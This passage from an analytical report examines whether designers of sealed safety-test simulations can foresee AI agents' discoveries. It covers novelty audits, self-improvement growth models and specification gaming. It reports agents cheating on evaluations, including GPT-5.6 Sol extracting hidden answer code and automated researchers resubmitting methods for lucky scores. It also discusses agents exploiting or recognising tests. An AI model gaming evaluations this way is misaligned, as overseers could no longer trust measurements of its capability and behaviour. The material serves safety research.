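A separate review came closer to measuring whether an expert would have thought of the idea. Three models judged whether each proposal went beyond the paper and whether few or none of ten researchers would list it. For 126 proposals (30%), at least two of the three judged that both conditions were met. The totals differed greatly between the proposing models, with 42 of Astra's 70 proposals qualifying but only 7 of Fable 5.1's. An audit of one model may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when the two have read much the same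 literature.

These figures don't show that originality rose from 1% to 30% over the summer, because Li and colleagues judged finished solutions to tasks with known answers, while Kanke's models proposed experiments and had a lower standard to meet. A model also assigned every label in Kanke's study, so it is uncertain how often human experts would agree with the labels.

The order of the proposals may matter more to designers than the totals. Of the experiments agents proposed first, 61% were on the lists of obvious ideas, compared with 35% of those they proposed fifth. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, whether they worked alone or in teams. A short test would mostly show designers what they already expected, because the surprises would come later.

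An outsider who reads an agent's proposal for an experiment can forecast the result about as well as the agent can. Kanke asked each agent for the probability that its experiment would pass a threshold the agent had set. He then asked for the same forecast from a fresh copy of the model that saw only the paper and the written proposals. The two were about equally accurate, and both did better than a forecast based on how often experiments usually passed. So designers who can read an agent's plans may be able to forecast its results without knowing everything that went into those plans.

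Two further studies of newer models support different conclusions. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) tested Fable 5.1 and Astra on improving algorithms for molecular relaxation, which moves a molecule's atoms towards a low-energy arrangement. Fable's larger gains seem to have come from combining corrections to the physical model with better reuse of earlier force calculations, which looks like more stacking of techniques. But *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark where agents must make discoveries without being told the form of the answer, suggests that the newest models are much better at discovery. Astra solved 48 of the 80 test worlds and Fable solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. When Astra and Fable tried again, the outcome matched their first attempt on only 78% of worlds.

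All these audits depend on judging what is new, and automated judges are unreliable at this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed research-agent systems and found that 38% reported some check for novelty, but none reported independent evidence that its check worked. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) compared ten automated checks with human judgments of 45 generated ideas, 28 of which annotators considered new. One check rejected 27 of those 28, while another accepted all 45 ideas, including the 17 that people had already carried out. The human labels were also imperfect, since only one annotator judged each idea and experts often disagree about novelty.

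### Circle packing and AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known example of a language model finding something new. The model writes programs, a scoring program tests them, and an evolutionary procedure chooses which earlier programs the model sees next. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems.

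One of these problems, now a standard test for research agents, is to place circles in a square of side 1 without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaResearch*, tried it with a system that filters ideas using a model trained on past peer reviews. Chung and Du (2025), in *The Station*, tried it with a small society of agents.

| Source of the packing | Sum of radii, 26 circles | Sum of radii, 32 circles |
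|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 2.634 | 2.936 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | 2.93794 |
| AlphaResearch | 2.636 | 2.939 |
| The Station | 2.63598 | 2.93957 |
| EurekAgent | 2.635999 | not reported |

These circle packings were new, and they don't need testing on fresh data because anyone can check that the circles fit. But the improvements are small. For 26 circles, AlphaEvolve beat the human record by about 0.07%, and EurekAgent later improved on AlphaEvolve's result by about 0.005%, using less than $11 in model fees. After the first few results, a forecaster could have predicted the size of the next gain quite well without knowing how the circles would be arranged.

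The agreement between systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later ones could build on published work. EurekAgent, for example, could search the web. Results on circle packing may also overstate what such agents can do. AlphaResearch beat the best human result on only two of its eight problems, and both were versions of circle packing.

An expert could have listed the main ingredients of the Station's winning method. It starts from many random arrangements, keeps the most promising ones, and refines them with linear programming, a standard way of optimising under constraints. Chung and Du acknowledge that these components are established and say the novelty is using the same optimisation engine for both stages.

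### The Station and autoresearch

Of these systems, the Station most resembles the small societies that Cannell wanted to simulate. Its five agents move between rooms, write papers, review their notes and send each other mail, with no central program directing them. New agents cannot see other agents' submissions for their first 50 turns, so that they don't all converge on the same idea too early. Unlike Cannell's agents, the Station's agents are language models with a computer and knowledge of our world.

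Chung and Du claim that some of the agents' methods go beyond recombining what the models had learned. Their example is a method for batch integration, which makes biological data from different experiments comparable. The agents adjusted it to how densely the data points were packed, an idea borrowed from clustering research. The method scored 0.5877, compared with 0.5867 for the previous best. The combination may be new, but it links two known ideas, so a forecast like those in Science4Cast might have anticipated it.

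The agents also produced a machine learning technique, a change to how a network normalises its inputs. With this change, the network solved 94.9% of puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, compared with 91.1% for the previous best method. That is a larger gain, but a Sokoban score is weak evidence about whether the same change would help train a large language model.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project also has coding agents optimise a target without supervision. Xin and colleagues cite it as evidence that general-purpose agents can set records when they have a clear measure of success. A record alone doesn't show whether an expert would have listed the change behind it beforehand, or whether that change would work at larger scale.

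### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An Anthropic project tested these questions more thoroughly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce bad behaviour in small language models. The ten types of behaviour included deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

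The score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall.

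For all ten types of behaviour, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further tests also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. These were still small by current standards, but in a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the agent had been optimising its data for the same audit.

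An expert who knew the main papers could have predicted the kinds of method the agents chose, but not the details that made one version better than the next. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach in the literature. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another.

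The agents also depended on the literature. In a trial on sycophancy, removing the initial literature review reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that agents without our literature would start at a disadvantage.

The agents seem to have chosen conventional methods more from habit than from an inability to find novel ones. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas had scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well as the conventional ones on the benchmarks, but in the behavioural audit one did much better and the other did worse. This matters to designers who rely on agents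 staying close to known methods, because a simple filter can push agents away from them.

Agents may also have a reason to explore more widely on their own. Zou and colleagues found that agents whose programs varied more tended to do better on several of the study's eight tasks. Chen and colleagues found no such relation when they measured variety by family of method. If wider exploration does improve results, training agents to do better research could make their discoveries harder to predict.

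On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours, but this comparison is less informative than it sounds. The 28 researchers had at most eight hours to develop their ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

### How a score can rise without a discovery

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by agents. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. Faulty scoring programs can also produce false records. While evaluating their own system, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found and corrected several scoring programs from earlier work that agents could exploit.

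People can also misjudge where a result came from, even when its score is valid. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, imagine an agent that runs 87 experiments and then submits a good program. The same model might have written an equally good program on the first day, so the score doesn't show that the experiments led to it. Their Discovery Certification Protocol checks whether they did in three stages, called gates.

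Gate 1 tests whether the result is a useful improvement, using data that the agent has not seen. Gate 2 gives fresh copies of the agent the same starting information, tools and budget, along with any web pages the original agent read. They do not receive its notes or experimental results, and they cannot make new measurements. If the original scored x, a fresh agent recovers the result by producing any valid solution that scores at least

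x − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance fixed in advance. The method need not be the same. The optional Gate 3 tests whether feedback from experiments helps, by comparing agents that receive real results with agents that receive uninformative messages.

Gate 2 is close to a direct test of foresight. If a fresh agent can reach the same score without doing the experiments, someone with a comparable model could have obtained an equally good result in advance. In a knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within certain limits, a single attempt by a fresh agent produced two different solutions good enough to count as recoveries. The original agent's experiments were therefore unnecessary, although its score was real.

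When no fresh agent succeeds, the protocol calculates how common success could still be. After n failures, the upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds is

p = 1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted risk of setting the limit too low. With α = 0.01 and 96 failures, p is about 4.7%, so an occasional success remains possible.

In two tests on real data, fresh agents failed to recover the original agent's result in all 96 attempts per test, but this does not mean that the original agents had invented anything. In both tests, the original agent had to fill in a table showing how well 16 versions of a data analysis performed. It started with 2 of the values, measured 8 more and predicted the remaining 6. The fresh agents had only the first 2 values, so it is unsurprising that they did worse. The original result depended on the extra measurements and required no new technique.

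Even agents allowed to make measurements often failed to repeat the original success, reaching the target in 9 of 30 attempts on one dataset and 16 of 30 on the other. Ning and colleagues ran all these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, so the protocol still needs independent trials. It also doesn't determine whether somebody elsewhere had already found the result, so scholars still have to check that.

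### New mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that 2026 models can go beyond known results, though some of the advances are tiny. On an open autocorrelation problem where lower values are better, Xin and colleagues improved the previous AI record from 1.502863 to 1.502861. Earlier AI systems had already made a much larger improvement on the best human figure, 1.509730.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unpublished model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers of those manuscripts mainly need to confirm that the formal statement means what the text claims. Mathematicians must check the rest, which OpenAI warned could contain errors, according to The Next Web. A Lean proof does not establish that a result is original, so it is too early to say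 how many of the 722 are both correct and new.

If even a modest share of the agents' reported discoveries hold up, it would be hard to maintain that language models only recombine known techniques. The discoveries might still be partly foreseeable. Mathematicians, for example, often state and believe a conjecture long before anyone can prove it. They have predicted the result but not the method, and the method may be the part that is useful elsewhere.

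Proofs are also a particular concern for sealed simulations because they don't require experiments. An agent good enough at mathematics could prove, without a computer, that one update rule converges faster than another, and the proof would hold in our world too.

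## Growth models and measurements of rapid self-improvement

Understanding a technique takes time, even when designers have the working code. The AutoML-Zero team had to delete and reinsert pieces of evolved programs to see which mattered, and Luo needed several experiments to learn what Disco103 does with its memory. Designers of a simulation can keep up if they understand each generation of techniques before the next arrives. If the generations keep coming faster, the designers will eventually fall behind. Economists have models of when this would happen, and a few have recently tried to fit them to data from AI companies.

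### When designers fall behind

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with given hardware, and let I be research input, such as the work of researchers. In the standard model, S grows at the rate

growth rate = k · S^(−b) · I^a.

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. The returns to research are r = a/b. If research input grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast.

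Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), and each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, a is larger than b, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

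For example, suppose b = 1, a = 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If a = 0.8 instead, each takes 1.15 times as long.

| Doubling | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 7th | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| 9th | 4.0 | 36.4 |
| 11th | 3.0 | 48.0 |

Suppose each doubling brings one generation of techniques, and the designers need four months to analyse each generation. With r = 1.2, they keep up for eight doublings, or about five years. The ninth doubling takes just under four months, so the ninth generation arrives before they have finished analysing the eighth. In the 20 months or so after the eighth generation arrives, eight more arrive, but the designers finish analysing only five. With r = 0.8, they have more time for each generation than for the last,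 so they never fall behind.

Faster analysis helps only for a while. If the designers need two months per generation, they keep up for 13 doublings instead of eight, but the five extra doublings take just 15 months or so in total. Taken literally, the model fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, so no fixed analysis time is short enough. To keep up, the designers would need AI systems to speed up their analysis as quickly as the discoveries accelerate.

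r determines whether the doublings shorten, but not how quickly. Economists usually assume that a is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the designers fall behind at the 17th doubling, after about ten years. Assuming one generation of techniques per doubling is also crude, because a doubling might come from one strange new architecture that takes a year to understand, or from dozens of small adjustments that a specialist would recognise at once.

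### Estimates of the returns to research

When software efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that both have been tripling every year, which gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

exactly on the borderline. Their figure for efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from text. Two other estimates cover the whole process of building a model and put the yearly gain at 3.5-fold and tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and research input still triples, r is about 2.1. The figure for research input is also uncertain, because the companies don't publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

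These estimates also affect the starting point of the illustration. Efficiency doubles every 7.6 months if it triples each year, and every 3.6 months if it grows tenfold. Designers who need four months per doubling would already be behind on the fastest estimate.

The standard model treats research input as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this has the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

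The tasks that only people can do limit the total. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can never exceed

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is what the human researchers would produce alone, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, an AI that can do half of the tasks can raise research output at most sixfold, however many copies are running. An AI that can do 90% of them can raise it about 370-fold. Better efficiency brings output closer to the limit, and better capability raises the limit.

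Self-improvement accelerates permanently only if the returns to research are above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency figure is the closest equivalent of r in the standard model.

The interval is too wide to help designers much. In the illustration, with b = 1, if r is 1.07, the designers fall behind at the 24th doubling, after about 14 years. By then the software is already eight million times as efficient as at the start, so slack may well run out first. If r is 2.52, the designers fall behind at the third doubling, after 16 months.

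Tadepalli also ran many simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and self-improvement accelerated without limit in 49% of them. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the speed of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Self-improvement accelerated without limit in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

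### Whether computing power limits research

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. These researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if AI labour multiplies but the number of experiments doesn't, good ideas may accumulate untested.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can make up for a shortage of computing power with more thought, for example by designing experiments more carefully. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year, and used them to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

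If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that self-improvement accelerates whenever r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which would make b negative. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because it would mean human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

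Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily research labour can substitute for computing power depended on how they measured computing power. When they counted it directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would mean that labour can readily replace it. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

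Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. The number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in their second model, depends on this ratio, so they were in effect assuming that this input had stayed constant for a decade, as they acknowledge. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

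The designers of a simulation control how much computing power the agents inside can use. If experiments are a bottleneck, designers can ration them to slow discovery and gain time for analysis. But they then see fewer of the techniques that agents with plenty of computing power would find.

### How much slack is left

Software efficiency stops doubling when nothing is left to improve. In the illustration with r = 1.2, the designers therefore fall behind only if efficiency can double more than eight times, to over 256 times its starting level.

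Cannell sees little room to improve on the brain's learning algorithms, and he thinks its hardware may also be close to the best possible trade-off. Engineers can no longer count on Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips, to produce hardware that is far better. He argues that rapid self-improvement is less likely if he is right about either the algorithms or the hardware, and that a very fast version is very unlikely if he is right about both.

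Millidge replied that nobody had measured the returns to an AI improving its own thinking, because no AI system yet did much of this. Millidge also thought a radically better design might still be undiscovered. It might need to combine a highly parallel network, like a brain, with a fast serial processor, like a computer's. Evolution could not have built this from biological parts, so the efficiency of brains is little evidence of how efficient it could be. Millidge hoped that a theory of why scaling laws hold would one day show how capable any learning system could become.

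Software has continued to improve since the two debated this in 2022. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is more than nine doublings, so software in 2019 had enough room for improvement that the designers in the illustration could fall behind. But Cannell's limit applies to systems that match the brain, and AI systems may have been catching up to the brain during this period, so their past progress doesn't show how much room is left.

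Estimates of how much further software efficiency can improve are close to guesswork. In a comment on Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an author explains that the estimate of software's limits came from asking various people how efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level and how large they guessed the gains would be. The author calls this estimate especially speculative and accepts that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

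Slack may also be unevenly distributed. Suppose that training has two necessary steps whose costs add up, so that overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both steps have an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency, A, is 0.5. If AI researchers can improve only the second step, A can at most double, to 1, and then stops improving until somebody works out how to improve the first step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as when a program has to run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. Designers could use this forecast to decide which kinds of techniques to prepare for first.

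### Techniques that need scale

An earlier study estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which techniques were responsible. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so a designer who correctly forecast the effect of each technique could still overestimate their combined effect.

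Most of the missing gains appeared only at larger scales. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level, which takes both longer. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

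The gap grows because the two systems learn at different rates. Suppose that, with computing power C, the avoidable error of the old method falls as C^(−p) and that of the new method falls as C^(−q), where q is larger than p. The new method can then match the old one with less computing power by a factor proportional to

C^(1 − p/q),

which rises without limit as C grows. Other techniques, including the newer transformer components, gave about the same gain at every size tested.

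At the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for balancing model size against training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The figures for 2023 are extrapolations, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study included no experiments on improvements in training data, and its total is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

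A small simulation may therefore fail to show what a technique is worth. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which capability equals

min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Suppose that A and T are both 100 inside a simulation, so capability is 10,000. An agent discovers an algorithm that raises A to 1,000. Capability stays at 10,000 because there isn't enough computing power to exploit the discovery. If the designers then release the agent and T rises to 1,000, capability jumps to 1,000,000. With the old algorithm it would have reached only 100,000.

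Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small systems worse and large ones better. An agent in a small simulation might not keep such an algorithm, since it brings no benefit there. Agents with little computing power would also have reason to look for different techniques. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers with fixed computing power might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Designers could then see many inventions in a small simulation and still learn little about what agents would invent with more computing power.

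Scale also makes estimates of r harder to interpret. In a hypothetical series of transformers, every model uses the same methods but is trained with more computing power than the one before. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient as a basic transformer because its methods never change. If part of the measured progress comes from growth in computing power, past data overstate how fast AI researchers could improve software on fixed hardware.

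### Measurements from AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough to keep the acceleration going. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If g is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point, the condition is

r · g · 6.5 > 1,

where 6.5 is roughly the number of points a model gains when its training compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. With r = 1, each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

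The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that is a gain of ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

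The conclusion depends heavily on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But the fourfold figure is probably too high. In another survey, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, technical workers put their own gains at between 1.4-fold and twofold. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

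The companies' other measures are hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 56% as long as before, so the researcher's output less than doubles. The extra lines of code may also be less valuable than the earlier ones.

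Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than coding, and AI has improved less at it. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions made during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures only research input. If software did not improve correspondingly faster, the increase would be evidence for a lower r.

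Spending more on AI agents that do research also seems to bring quickly diminishing returns. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. If it is typical, multiplying the number of agents would mostly use up the easy discoveries sooner.

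### Ways to imitate a gain in intelligence

Designers who can't wait for an agent to improve itself can make it more capable by giving it more computing power, replacing its underlying model, or adding a technique they had held back.

Deciding how much computing power to add is difficult. Designers who had only LSTMs and wanted to imitate the invention of the transformer would have needed 7.9 times as much at one level of accuracy and 29 times as much at another. Imitating the nine doublings in the illustration would take 512 times the starting amount. Unless designers have that much to spare, they must begin with an agent far smaller than the best they could build, and a small agent may behave differently from a large one. The enlarged agent also keeps learning by the same rule, so the judges see greater capability but none of the other changes that a new technique might bring.

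Designers can upgrade a research agent by swapping in a stronger language model and keeping the agent's notes, tools and instructions. The upgrade includes real improvements in algorithms, perhaps some that the judges have never studied. But the stronger model's developers decided how to train it, so its behaviour doesn't show what sort of successor the first agent would have built. In a sealed simulation, the designers would also have to train the replacement inside the simulated world to keep modern knowledge out. The first agent's notes would leave out whatever it had learned but never put into words.

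Installing a withheld technique changes how the agent itself works. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by replacing four modern components with older ones. Designers could raise an agent with such a network and modernise it later, but the improvement would probably be small. At 2023 training budgets, all the techniques in the study whose benefit did not depend on scale together gave only a 2.6-fold gain. Withholding the transformer itself would allow a much larger improvement, but an LSTM's weights don't fit into a transformer. The designers would have to train a new network to imitate the old agent, and they could not be sure that it was still the same agent in the ways that mattered.

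Judges who know which technique is coming know what to look for, so a separate team could choose the technique, keep it secret, and measure how long the judges take to notice and understand it. This would give designers a measured figure to replace the four months in the illustration, although only for techniques that people had already invented. The team could also schedule the upgrades at shorter and shorter intervals to find out when the judges fall behind. But the agent in this test would not choose its upgrades, whereas an agent that improves itself chooses which abilities to improve and whether to tell anyone.

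## What unforeseen discoveries do to a safety test

Even simple agents can defeat a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to know how digital organisms, which are self-copying programs, cope with frequent harmful mutations. He tried to remove mutations that made an organism copy itself faster, because they would have confused the result. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

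For a while the copying rates stayed level, but then they started to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) also describes his attempts to fix this. He first gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. The rates kept rising because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

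Mutation produced some organisms that copied themselves slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere, and the test deleted their competitors. None of the organisms knew they were in a test.

### Surprises in simulated worlds

In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. Dharna and colleagues recount that the first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and backed away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and penalised agents for leaving it. The hiders then learned to block the entrances to rooms, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

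The researchers had hoped for inventions like these, but later ones depended on flaws in the simulated physics. An agent could push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall, which put it out of the seekers' reach. Climbing a ramp to get over a wall would also work in the real world, but surfing on a box would not. Designers who see an unfamiliar technique in a simulation have to work out whether it would work outside the simulation too.

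The problem is worse when the simulated world is a neural network. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game *Doom*. The agent got high scores partly by exploiting the network's mistakes, moving in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. The researchers warned that this strategy would fail in the real game, where the agent's movements can't stop fireballs from forming.

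Researchers trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game, and to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, but the new agents succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers then found that the agents had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a random one, and eventually one looked like the Oracle. The scoring program counted this as success. The flaw had always been there, but earlier algorithms had not found it. The researchers guessed that their agents had explored more thoroughly.

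None of this shows how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues sent out a call for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. Dharna and colleagues chose 26. Nobody counted the runs that went as expected, so the collections could look the same whether one experiment in ten produces a surprise or one in ten thousand.

The stories show that experienced researchers can overlook flaws in worlds they built themselves, even when the agents are far less capable than an AGI. Lehman and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, so readers may think they would have seen these flaws coming.

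### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

Unexpected behaviour can make it hard to judge an agent's capability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

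| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

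It is not obvious how to score a cheating attempt. The model might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case a failing mark understates its ability, or it might have cheated because it couldn't do the task. Finding the exploit also takes skill, but not the skill METR wanted to measure.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to forecast what a model can do, though a new discovery could break the trend.

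Designers may not know how capable an agent is even while they are watching it. If their measurements of its capability differ by a factor of 24, they can hardly tell whether a technique has doubled that capability.

### When the deployed agent is a different agent

A discovery can invalidate a test result in three ways. It can turn the tested agent into a different one, help the agent recognise or exploit the test, or make the agent so capable that values which worked well in the test no longer do.

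The agent changes most obviously when it applies a new technique to itself after release. How much of the test result still applies depends on the technique. If the technique only halves the cost of running the agent, the agent will respond to any situation as it did before, although its owners can now afford twice as many copies. If the technique changes how the agent learns, the agent may draw different conclusions from the same experiences, so its good behaviour in the simulation becomes much weaker evidence. If the agent uses the technique to train a successor, the successor may never have been in the simulation.

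OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the weights as they stood at the end of training, so when the evaluation started there was no gap between the model being tested and the fully trained one. A developer can't do this for an agent that keeps learning after release, because it has no final checkpoint.

The change can also happen in the middle of a test. Suppose judges rate 100 of an agent's decisions, and the agent acquires a better learning procedure after the 90th. It behaves well in 95% of the decisions before the change and in half of those after it. Its average is still a respectable 90.5%, although the agent that would leave the simulation behaves well only half the time. Designers should therefore look for sudden changes within a run and give much more weight to what happens after them, though ten later decisions would give them little evidence.

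### When the agent recognises or exploits the test

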